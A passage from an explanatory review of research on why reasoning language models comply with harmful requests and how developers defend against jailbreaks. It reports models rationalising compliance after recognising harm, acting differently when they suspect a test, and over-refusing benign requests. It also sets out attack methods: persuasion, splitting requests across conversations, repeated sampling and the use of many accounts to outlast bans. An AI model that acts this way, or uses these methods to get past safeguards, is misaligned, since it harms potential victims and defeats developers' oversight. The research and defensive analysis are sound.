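| o1 | 0 | 55 | 26.3 | 10.0 |
| o3-mini | 0 | 54 | 42.5 | 11.2 |
| STAIR | 0 | 40 | 33.1 | 28.4 |
| STAR-1 | 0 | 66 | 40.0 | 32.0 |
| ARMOR | 0 | 6 | 0.3 | 14.0 |

The middle four models all reason about safety, and none complied with a plain request, but the adaptive attacks still succeeded on 40% to 66% of requests. Zhao, Ma and colleagues attribute this to how the models interpreted the user's intent. STAIR and STAR-1 often accepted the disguised request as the real one, so they checked the wrong request against the policy. When ARMOR identified the intent correctly, its response was safe every time.

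There is reason for some caution about ARMOR's own figures. Every rate for the adaptive attacks is a multiple of 2%, which suggests that the test used only about 50 requests. ARMOR was trained partly on prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, so the 0.3% was not measured on unfamiliar material. ARMOR also refused over four times as many safe questions as the model it started from.

The ablations bear directly on the optimistic argument, because they show that a list of manipulation tricks helps much more in a model trained to apply it. Adding the strategy library and the policy to o1's prompt lowered its compliance on WildJailbreak only from 26.3% to 25.0%, and o3-mini's from 42.5% to 34.1%. ARMOR without the library and policy complied 26.3% of the time, the same as o1 without them.

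That practice carried over to some new tricks. Against four strategies missing from its library, ARMOR complied at most 1.0% of the time, apparently because an existing entry was close enough. Without a library, it complied 1.7% to 20.1% of the time. Adding the four strategies to the library reduced compliance to zero for all of them.

### Checking a draft answer instead

A model can refuse a manipulative request without identifying the trick. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that harmful intent can be hard to find in a request but is usually plain in the answer. Their method, ReSA, trains a model to summarise the answer it would give, check that summary against safety policies, and only then reply or refuse. The user sees only the final reply.

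The training data required harmful drafts that most models would refuse to write, so these came from a model whose developers had left refusals out of its training. The full set has 80,426 examples, including harmless requests made to look like jailbreaks, which the earlier consistency-training experiments lacked.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on StrongREJECT. The averages cover plain requests and seven sets of jailbreaks.

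| Training | Safe answers, judged by Llama Guard (%) | Safe answers, judged by a second classifier (%) | Safe answers under one adaptive attack (%) | Safe *XSTest* questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.1 | 65.3 | 26.2 | 6.4 |
| Supervised safety training without a draft | 71.7 | 84.9 | 32.9 | 5.2 |
| STAIR | 82.0 | 94.6 | 42.2 | 36.0 |
| ReSA, supervised | 90.5 | 95.8 | 69.7 | 2.8 |
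| ReSA, reinforcement learning | 99.3 | 99.6 | 96.8 | 0.8 |

Llama Guard supplied the reward for the reinforcement learning, so the second classifier gives a fairer measure of the bottom row, and its results agree with Llama Guard's.

The improvement seems to come from checking a draft, and not just from the extra data. Cao and colleagues trained one version on 63,000 examples with drafts, all from WildJailbreak, and it resisted several kinds of jailbreak better than a model trained on 262,000 examples from the same source without drafts. Their own version of deliberative alignment gave safe answers 90.0% of the time on two sets of jailbreaks, compared with 93.3% for supervised ReSA. That gap is modest and depends on how faithfully they reproduced OpenAI's method.

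After reinforcement learning, Llama refused 4.0% of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, up from 0.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B refused 11.2%, also up from 0.8%. Some of Qwen's extra safety may therefore come from refusing requests because they look like jailbreaks. Writing the draft also slowed Qwen from 58 to 77 seconds on a set of mathematics problems, although it was quicker on harmful requests because it stopped after a short refusal.

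Both defences depend on the model correctly inferring the aim of a request, and models can fail to do this even without a persuasive disguise. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared forbidden requests that appeared word for word with the same requests broken into fragments. In the longest contexts, models responded safely to 95% of the intact requests and 42% of the fragmented ones. With no surrounding text, the figures were 100% and 55%.

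### Recognition and refusal as separate outcomes

A test that counts only refusals cannot show whether a model recognised the harm. In *Compositional Unalignment*, an audit of models that take images as well as text, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) therefore judge separately whether a response shows awareness of the specific hazard and whether it withholds help.

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard recognised | Genuine refusal | Informed compliance |
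| Hazard missed | Blind refusal | Deflection |

Suppose a reader on chapter 3 of *Heron Street* asks for a quiz that happens to require naming the murderer. In a genuine refusal, the model declines and points out that the quiz would spoil the ending. In a blind refusal, it gives a stock apology that it would give to any quiz request. In informed compliance, it points out the spoiler but writes the quiz anyway. In deflection, it writes a harmless quiz about the street without detecting the problem.

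If the optimistic argument is right, a model that recognises a hazard will give a genuine refusal. Informed compliance, where the model recognises the hazard and complies anyway, is therefore evidence against the argument. Blind refusal, where the model refuses without recognising the hazard, also matters because it makes the model look more perceptive than it is. Lee and colleagues count only genuine refusals as safe responses to explicitly harmful requests.

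The reasons a model gives for refusing are weak evidence that it recognised manipulation. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason 92% of the time, while some older models often produced something close to a template. But a model could judge a request accurately and still refuse with a template, or give an ethical reason out of learned habit. Reasoning did not guarantee refusal either. Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned on complied most often, at 38%, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not reason before answering, complied least often, at 8%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the gap cannot be attributed to reasoning alone.

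### Self-jailbreaking

The clearest measurements of informed compliance come from tests that involved no manipulation. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared open-weight models before and after training on harmless reasoning tasks, mainly mathematics and code. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the unmodified StrongREJECT requests, and the reasoning versions to between 60% and 95%.

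The effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Phi models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, after both supervised training and reinforcement learning. The s1.1 models showed it after training on only 1,000 examples. Yong and Bach searched those examples for the phrases that the models later used to justify complying and found none of the frequent ones.

For 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, the chain of thought contained at least one sentence that argued against refusing. A model might suppose that someone asking how to steal card details was a security professional testing a shop's defences, although the user had not said so. Other models decided that the question was hypothetical, or for a story. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for harmful behaviour in chains of thought, calls this pattern intent rationalisation, in which the model assumes the user means well and treats that assumption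 as permission.

In more than 85% of these cases, the model had also written that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked directly whether the requests were safe or unsafe, the same models classified 95% to 99% of them correctly.

Multiplying the low figures (60%, 20% and 85%) gives a rough estimate that informed compliance of this kind occurred in 10% of all requests, and multiplying the high ones (95%, 60% and 85%) gives 48%. The extremes may not belong to the same model, so the real range is probably narrower. Yong and Bach set a low threshold for harm (2 on a scale from 1 to 5), so some of the answers may have been only mildly harmful.

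#### Reasons or excuses

The rationalising sentences may not cause the compliance, since a model already inclined to comply could produce them as a by-product. To investigate, Yong and Bach measured two directions in the activations of s1.1-7B, one for compliance and one for perceived harm. This extended the earlier finding that models encode harm and refusal separately.

The compliance signal was strongly positive at the end of the request, before any reasoning, whereas in the original Qwen model it was strongly negative. This suggests that the training made the model more compliant in general, which would also explain why 40% to 80% of harmful answers came with no rationalising.

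But the reasoning itself seems to have some effect. In one chain of thought that the researchers followed sentence by sentence, perceived harm fell and compliance rose as the excuses accumulated. Strengthening the harm signal just after an excuse could bring refusals back. The excuses could also jailbreak other models, which would be surprising if they had no effect of their own.

#### A small remedy

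With as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety added to its training data, a version of s1.1-7B refused over 95% of requests on safety benchmarks and maintained its reasoning performance. Cao and colleagues likewise found that training Qwen2.5-7B on 500 answer-then-check examples gave it an average safety score of 0.89, compared with 0.94 for the full set.

So the models could still recognise harm, and a little training was enough to link that recognition to refusal again. OpenAI's method for its o-series models already includes safety data at this stage, so rates of 60% to 95% don't indicate how such products behave. The rates do show that developers can't assume a model that refuses reliably will still refuse after they train it further on something harmless.

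### Persuasion and the wish to please

A persuasive user gives a model the kind of excuse for complying that a self-jailbreaking model invents for itself. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and elsewhere have tested whether persuasion techniques from psychology, such as appeals to authority, work on language models.

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) first tested GPT-4o-mini, which answers without a chain of thought. They asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. GeekWire reports that the study included 28,000 conversations.

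Persuasion can still increase compliance in models that reason before answering, though one might expect such models to recognise the manipulation. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Over 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance with the drug requests from 35.3% to 51.3%.

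On balance, persuasion therefore overturned about a quarter of the refusals the reasoning models would otherwise have given (16.0 points out of 64.7), compared with 58% for GPT-4o-mini. Reasoning may account for some of the improvement, but the models also differ in age, developer and training, and the GPT-4o-mini figure also includes insults. The reasoning models complied with more than a third of the requests without any persuasion, so persuasion does not explain most of their compliance in the persuasion condition. All three are the smaller, cheaper models in their product lines, and an average can hide large differences between them.

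The experiments measured compliance, not recognition. They leave open whether the models missed the harm, or recognised it and gave in.

The models may have given in because training had made them too eager to please. If so, a less sycophantic model should refuse more. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested this on three Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion to 35 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model on sycophantic answers, and in some versions they artificially supplied an internal signal associated with sycophancy during training. This reduced the model's need to learn the behaviour itself, so less sycophancy remained when they removed the signal.

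In the largest model, this left 62.0% less sycophancy than ordinary fine-tuning did, but refusal of direct harmful requests rose by only 2.1%. In the smallest model, refusal fell, and random signals could produce gains as large as those from the targeted signal. Sycophancy therefore does not explain much of the compliance with direct harmful requests, at least in these models.

The signal mattered more when the user pressed the model to comply. When the researchers added a fixed passage urging compliance, models fine-tuned on sycophantic answers refused much less often. Supplying the signal during training improved refusal under this pressure by 22.2% in the 9-billion-parameter model and 41.1% in the largest one, relative to ordinary fine-tuning. In the largest model, this recovered about 95% of the drop in refusal caused by fine-tuning. These results come from selected versions of each model,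 so they may be near the best case.

Wang and colleagues found that a model's sensitivity to pressure can change considerably while its refusal of plain requests hardly changes, so a test without pressure would miss the difference. They did not measure whether the model recognised harm, and they treat it only as a hypothesis that a model "knows" a request is harmful and answers to please the user.

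### Believing that the request is a test

Models sometimes write in their chain of thought that the user may be testing them. A model that believes this might comply to show that it can follow instructions, or refuse to show that it is safe. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) looked for both reactions in Qwen3-32B. They took 55 prompts from FORTRESS, a public set of dangerous requests, choosing those that most often made the model mention a test, and ran each one 500 times.

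| What the chain of thought treated as being tested | Share of runs (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of a test | 65.1 | 34.7 |
| Ability, such as following instructions | 10.4 | 42.6 |
| Safety, such as willingness to refuse | 10.9 | 79.8 |
| Both | 7.2 | 54.1 |
| A test of no particular kind | 4.0 | 77.2 |

On the same prompts, the model complied more often when it mentioned a test of ability (57.3% of the time) than when it mentioned a test of safety (25.2%).

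This does not show that believing in a test makes a model comply, because the model refused least often when it mentioned no test at all. By the table's figures, those runs produced about 77% of the non-refusals, and runs that mentioned only a test of ability produced about 11%. Even the 11% may be unusually high, given how the researchers chose the prompts.

They also tried to establish cause by inserting a sentence about testing into chains of thought that had not mentioned it. According to the results section, sentences about safety tests raised compliance and most sentences about ability tests lowered it, but the discussion reports the reverse. The discussion's version fits the rest of the paper, so "compliance" in the results section may be a mistake for "refusal". In either case, the experiment compares kinds of test with one another and with a general remark about being tested, but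 it does not compare believing in a test with having no such belief.

The overall refusal rate was 44.7%, ten percentage points higher than in the runs with no mention of a test. A safety evaluation that is recognisable as a test may therefore overstate how often a model refuses in ordinary use.

### Whether more reasoning closes the gap

Some of these failures are consistent with the model having reasoned too little, which more reasoning would fix. Zhao, Ma and colleagues collected the prompts that were hardest for ARMOR, on which it was safe 74% of the time. Generating up to 16 candidates and letting a trained scorer choose among them raised this to 92%. But the gain came from selecting good reasoning rather than from lengthening a single chain of thought. A variant of ARMOR whose safety reasoning was a third as long resisted the adaptive attacks just as well. They succeeded 5% of the time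 against the variant and 6% against the original.

More reasoning effort can also make a model look cautious when it is failing to finish its tasks. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where information on one screen, such as an allergy, makes an action on another harmful. At high reasoning effort, GPT-6.1-sol almost never completed the harmful action. But it reached the step limit in 94.7% of the harmful tasks and 74.7% of their harmless counterparts, usually while cycling between the same few pages. The paper does not count this as greater safety than at low effort.

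What the training rewards seems to matter more than how much the model reasons. Models trained to reason only about mathematics or code recognised almost all harmful requests but still answered most of them, so they fail after judging the request. Models trained to reason about safety fail earlier, when they accept the disguise as the real request. Noticing the trick matters least, since ReSA resists most jailbreaks without naming them and o1 gained little from a list of them.

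Reasoning gives an attacker more to argue with when the decision depends on who the user is and why they are asking. The model cannot check a claimed profession or purpose, and self-jailbreaking shows that it may supply one unprompted. The content of a draft answer is harder to dispute, which may be one reason ReSA does well. But a rule that ignored purpose would also refuse people with legitimate reasons, such as hired penetration testers.

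## Requests whose harm does not show in the text

A model can understand a request and still lack the fact that determines whether it should help. The invented spoiler rule lets a model discuss the culprit in *Heron Street* with anyone who has finished the book. Suppose two people each write, "I finished *Heron Street* last year. Who was the murderer again?" One has finished it and forgotten the ending, while the other is impatient and still on chapter 3. The rule allows the model to answer only the first person, but it receives the same words from both.

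A system that sees only those words has to refuse both people equally often. On this pair, Youden's J, the gap between the two refusal rates, is therefore 0, and no amount of training can raise it. The developer can only choose how often to refuse. If q is the share of senders with a forbidden purpose, refusing does less damage on average when:

q × (harm from helping one of them) > (1 − q) × (cost of turning away a legitimate user)

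If one sender in 1,000 is dishonest, refusing makes sense only when helping that person would do more than 999 times as much damage as refusing an honest one. A spoiled novel wouldn't do that much damage, but help with a dangerous pathogen might.

Developers regularly face dual-use requests, whose text does not show whether the user intends harm. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) points out that the skills a security team uses to find and fix a flaw also let an attacker exploit it. An earlier version of Anthropic's rules blocked high-risk dual-use work such as exploiting a vulnerability by default, but let defenders apply for permission to do it.

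Anyone can claim to be a hired penetration tester. If a model gives more help in response to that claim, dishonest users can get the same help by lying, but if it ignores the claim, honest users gain nothing by explaining themselves. Even a true claim does not guarantee that the request is harmless, because a real security professional can still attack a system without permission.

### What a filter cannot learn from an answer

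Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, tried to prove that some of these limits hold for any filter, however good. They define censorship as a function f that passes a text x if it belongs to a permitted set P and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text x′, such as a refusal:

f(x) = x if x ∈ P, and x′ otherwise

Their main target is semantic censorship, where the meaning of a text determines whether it belongs to P.

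Glukhov and colleagues begin with computer programs. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory, shows that no algorithm can correctly determine for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. No filter can therefore reliably sort all programs into harmful and harmless ones. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but note that detecting malware is hard in practice too.

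Their second argument covers texts of limited length, and it needs three assumptions:

- If a text is forbidden, so is any disguised version that the recipient can turn back into the original.
- The model can apply any reversible disguise that the user describes.
- The filter sees only the model's output and does not know which disguises the user can undo.

Under these assumptions, a filter can be consistent only if it permits everything or nothing. Suppose it permits an output x and forbids a text y. Some reversible transformation turns y into x, so x could be an encoding of y, and by the first assumption the filter should have forbidden x too. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted output. In the spoiler example, a reader could have set up a code with the model in which a remark about rain means the gardener did it, and a filter that checks only the remark would have no reason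 to block it.

The argument depends heavily on the step from "could be" to "should have forbidden". A filter that must never pass a disguised text has to block everything, but a filter that may make mistakes can go by what is likely, and a remark about rain is almost never a disguised text. The theorem doesn't estimate how much work an attacker needs to do. It also gives no error rate, so a classifier that stopped 99 attacks in 100 would be compatible with it.

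The other assumptions don't always hold either. Language models in 2023 made too many mistakes to apply every transformation correctly, though Glukhov and colleagues expected tools that run code to help. A filter given both the request and the answer may also receive the instructions for the disguise, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result does not cover such filters. They also left out methods that use a model's internal activations, such as the harmfulness direction, but doubted that these could offer guarantees.

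### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

Glukhov and colleagues' third argument does not depend on disguises. A user may obtain something forbidden by asking for permitted parts in separate conversations and putting them together. They write this as:

w = S(e_1, e_2, …, e_n)

Here w is the forbidden text, each e is a permitted part, and S is the structure that combines them. A filter that checks one conversation at a time receives a single part without S.

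Suppose the reader on chapter 3 opens a new conversation about each character in *Heron Street* and asks where that person was on the night of the murder. None of the answers names the culprit, but together they give everyone except the gardener an alibi, so the reader knows who did it. Glukhov and colleagues point out that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, in which several robots together poison someone by each performing a task that looks innocent.

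This argument makes the strong assumption that the user knows what to ask for and how to assemble it. Every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, for example, but a user would need to know the text already to assemble it from them. The danger is greatest when the parts are hard to make but easy to combine, and least when the hard part is working out the plan. Glukhov and colleagues therefore say that the practical risk needs judging case by case. They did not measure how often real attackers succeed this way.

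Seeing all the parts of a forbidden request together helps a model recognise it, but models in the long-context study described earlier still often missed such requests. When the parts are spread across separate conversations, the model can't see them together at all.

A developer could rule out bad combinations by allowing only a fixed set of approved inputs and outputs and checking every way of combining them. That would reduce the model to a large lookup table, and there could be so many combinations that checking them all is impractical. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem and adapting older tools such as access controls and user monitoring.

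### Safe completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. It trains the model to give the most helpful answer that would be safe regardless of who received it, instead of deciding from the request whether the user means harm.

The weakness of the older approach shows in o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse. It fully answered a technical question about setting off pyrotechnics, but refused a slightly more suspicious-sounding version that asked for the same information. The wording changed o3's assessment of the user, although the answer would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

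OpenAI first rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. The old version was based on whether a user was seeking advice or instructions for something illegal. The new one is based on whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", for example by giving a procedure, solving a practical problem or disclosing sensitive data. The model may answer a question about car thieves' strategies with a broad overview of commonly known methods. Stated intent still matters, so the model should refuse to give even general information to someone who says they want to blow up a building.

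Training follows deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of teaching a model to reason about the written policy, but the example answers now come in three forms:

- A direct answer, when the request is harmless.
- A safe completion, which gives general guidance without operational detail.
- A refusal that explains itself briefly and suggests an alternative.

In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores safety, s, and another scores helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

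r = h × s

Severe violations get a safety score of 0 and borderline ones something in between. An answer can earn its helpfulness score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering a useful alternative. With invented scores, replies to the question about car thieves might compare like this:

| Reply | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
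| Broad overview of well-known methods | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Overview with some usable detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Rule-based rewards add helpfulness and safety terms, so if the weights are bad, a very helpful answer could make up for a violation. Multiplying the terms prevents this when the safety term, s, is 0. It also discourages bare refusals, which refusal training does not.

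#### Results against refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair used a setup like that of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and differed only in the type of safety training. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, data and general ability. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

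In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts, although it fell slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity. GPT-5 Thinking beat o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but some of that gain may come from GPT-5 Thinking being a more capable model.

On malicious prompts, the controlled model's safe answers scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. But a hard refusal scores 1 by definition and an answer with safety education scores 2, so a model could gain a point just by explaining the danger. The gains on benign and dual-use prompts, which matter more to legitimate users, were small.

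Human reviews supported the automated results. Three to five people judged the answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Judged safe: refusal training (%) | Judged safe: safe completions (%) | Judged more helpful: refusal training (%) | Judged more helpful: safe completions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87 | 90 | 30 | 53 |
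| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85 | 90 | 32 | 56 |

GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The two models in the controlled pair were equally safe on these prompts, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

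Anthropic was also moving this way. Yuan and colleagues note that its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, reported a preference for answers that were both within policy and more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach, keeping the existing boundary between refused and answered requests but making the refusals more constructive.

#### What remains for the user's identity to settle

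Safe completions give both senders of an identical request the same answer, so J is still 0, but each mistake is less serious because the dishonest sender gets little that is dangerous and the honest one gets something useful. This works well when the harm comes from the details, but badly for the *Heron Street* question, where the forbidden information is a single name and a partial answer would not satisfy the person who has finished the book. Penetration testers have a similar problem, since they often need the operational detail that the model withholds.

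The method also does little to prevent someone from splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. The reward models score one prompt and one final answer at a time, so individually safe answers can each get the highest score even if someone later combines them into something harmful.

### Giving verified users a less restricted model

When the harm of a request depends on who is asking, a developer can check who the user is outside the conversation. In June 2026, Anthropic launched two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers with the cyber safeguards lifted. Shortly after the launch, a US government order led Anthropic to suspend both versions for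 a time.

Fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions switched to the older model, according to Anthropic's early data. But an average over all sessions doesn't show how much the switching affected people who work in the restricted fields. The models' system card reports that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, so a defender without special access gained little from the new model for that work. Anthropic later rewrote the biology classifier's rules to allow more benign uses.

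The company has kept this arrangement for later models and widened access to it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids |
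| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Individuals must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Firms that want Red Team Access must provide further evidence, such as a testing accreditation, and confirm that they do background checks. No tier permits extortion, mass destruction of data or any request with a stated malicious purpose.

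Identity checks may not be enough to get defenders' requests completed unless the model is also changed. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two levels of access for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue removes the safeguards around the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained further to refuse less. On OpenAI's internal test of advanced cyber requests, the general model completed 1.5% with its safeguards on and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

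So on these requests, removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference, because the model's own training still led it to refuse this kind of request, whoever sent it. The test was designed to cover advanced work, such as developing chains of exploits, so it does not measure how much Daybreak Blue helps with ordinary defence.

OpenAI restricted the cyber features of its later model Astra more tightly. It planned to first give a group of testers access to the most advanced features, then extend defensive use through Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

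Verification can distinguish between people who send identical requests, which training on the text alone cannot do. Suppose 1,000 people send the same advanced request, 990 of them for legitimate reasons, and the developer approves 600 of the legitimate users and one of the other ten. If the model helps only approved users, it refuses 90% of the forbidden requests and about 39% of the allowed ones. J, the difference between these two rates, rises from 0 without verification to about 0.51.

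In this example, most of the remaining errors affect legitimate users without approval. Independent penetration testers can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access on their own, however well qualified they are. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cyber defenders had faced high refusal rates across leading models. Governments can also control who gets access. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved, and that OpenAI objected to this becoming the long-term default.

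Approved but dishonest users are rarer and possibly more dangerous, because they get a model with fewer safeguards. Identity checks establish who holds an account and perhaps what their job is, but not what they will do with an answer. Someone may also steal an approved account. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September 2026, which makes theft harder but does not stop an approved user who turns malicious.

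### Monitoring across conversations

A developer has to look at the parts of a divided-up harmful project together to detect it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough, because sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts. With Fable 5, the company therefore began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. It promised not to train on this data and to log each time an employee viewed it.

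In the *Heron Street* example, monitoring could connect the questions about alibis but could not show whether they came from a reader trying to spoil the ending or a teacher preparing a quiz. Patterns across conversations can therefore be dual-use as well. Harmless work, particularly in security research, produces patterns that resemble attacks. Anthropic's announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rate, so it's hard to say how much of the misuse split across conversations the system catches.

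Storing a month of conversations reduces privacy for every user of these models, almost all of whom have done nothing wrong. Many businesses in regulated industries told Anthropic that this requirement made the models difficult to use. In response, Anthropic lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys, while its automated systems look for signs of misuse. Warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.

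This should work well against a stolen password or a dishonest employee, since the customer wants to catch both. It is weaker against an organisation that is itself misusing the model, because that organisation would review its own warnings. OpenAI has tested a system that instead sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without revealing the underlying prompts or answers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI would then receive the warning, but would have less evidence to judge whether it was a false alarm.

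Until customer-controlled storage is ready, Anthropic has made exceptions for some customers who already had an agreement that it would store none of their data. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* extends these exceptions to eligible members of the verification program, so Anthropic temporarily doesn't store the conversations of some of the people with the fewest restrictions.

Monitoring is also limited to one company's service. If someone takes one part of a project to Anthropic's model, another to OpenAI's and a third to an open-weight model running on their own computer, no single developer sees enough of the project to recognise it.

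## Repeated attempts by an attacker who adapts

An attacker can also keep asking, with or without rewording the request. The software usually picks each token partly at random, so even the same wording can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

Suppose that each try obtains forbidden help with probability p and that the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, so n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

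P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Success rate per try (p) | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A model that fails once in 1,000 tries would look excellent in most of the tests described so far, but someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower that chance to 1%, the developer has to cut the failure rate a hundredfold, to about 0.001% per try.

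Most public tests are too small to confirm such a rate. If a model refuses every one of n independent test requests, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). A model that refuses all 313 StrongREJECT requests could therefore still fail on nearly 1% of such requests. Confirming a rate of 0.001% would take about 300,000 refusals in a row.

### When tries are not independent

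An attacker's attempts are often correlated, which can make repetition less useful. Suppose one attacker in 100 has a method that works 10% of the time, and the other 99 have methods that never work. The average success rate is 0.1% per try, but after 1,000 tries each, only one attacker in 100 has succeeded, compared with about 63 if each try independently had a 0.1% chance. The developer loses this advantage if the successful attacker publishes the method.

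The average also doesn't show which wordings are most likely to succeed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) found that many requests have a small chance of producing a bad output, and that much of the risk in deployment often comes from those with the largest chances. A developer expecting 10,000 requests should therefore estimate how likely the riskiest one in 10,000 is to produce a bad output. If an attacker finds a wording that works 20% of the time, ten attempts with it have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

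Attackers who learn from refusals raise the chance that each try succeeds as they go. Suppose that chance starts at 0.1% and doubles after every ten tries. After 70 tries, the attacker has a 73% chance of having succeeded at least once, compared with 7% if the chance per try had stayed at 0.1%.

Account bans limit the number of tries. If each failed try has a probability b of getting the account banned, the chance of succeeding before a ban is:

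P(success before ban) = p / (p + (1 − p)b)

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and a 2% chance of getting the account banned, an attacker has about a 4.8% chance of succeeding before being banned. With 20 accounts, that chance rises to 62%, so bans work best when new accounts are hard to get. A developer could also ban accounts more readily, but this would ban more legitimate users whose requests resemble attacks. Bans can't stop someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

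### Measuring what remains reachable

A test that records one answer to each request gives little information about how likely each attempt is to succeed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that a model could refuse a request once and give a harmful answer when asked again in the same words. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks. The paper recommends reporting failure rates for several numbers of attempts. It cautions that some of the extra successes from repeated attempts may be incoherent answers that the automated grader wrongly counted as harmful.

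Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, estimate the probability of harmful replies directly from the model's token probabilities. They build a tree of possible replies, keeping up to two of the most probable next tokens at each step and stopping after eight tokens, so the tree has at most 256 paths. A judge model labels the end of each path as harmful or safe, and they add up the probabilities of the harmful paths.

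Researchers tested four small open-weight models on 100 forbidden requests. None gave a harmful answer when the software always chose the most probable token, so a conventional test would rate all four as perfectly safe. When replies were sampled randomly, the probability of a harmful one was 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral 7B. For a single request with a probability of 0.211, ten random samples would include at least one harmful reply 91% of the time, compared with 2% of the time at a probability of 0.002.

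To include an attacker's effort, Kapoor and colleagues record the highest harmful probability among all the prompts tried so far:

GAS(q) = max H(x_i), for i = 0, 1, …, q

GAS stands for generative-attack susceptibility. x_0 is the original request, x_1 to x_q are the attacker's variants, and H is the harmful probability found by the tree method. After 18 known jailbreak templates, Mistral's score rose to 0.782 and the Qwen models' scores rose to about 0.91. Mistral was by far the weakest model before the attack, but the Qwen models were weaker afterwards. The ranking of models therefore depends on how much effort the attacker is assumed to make.

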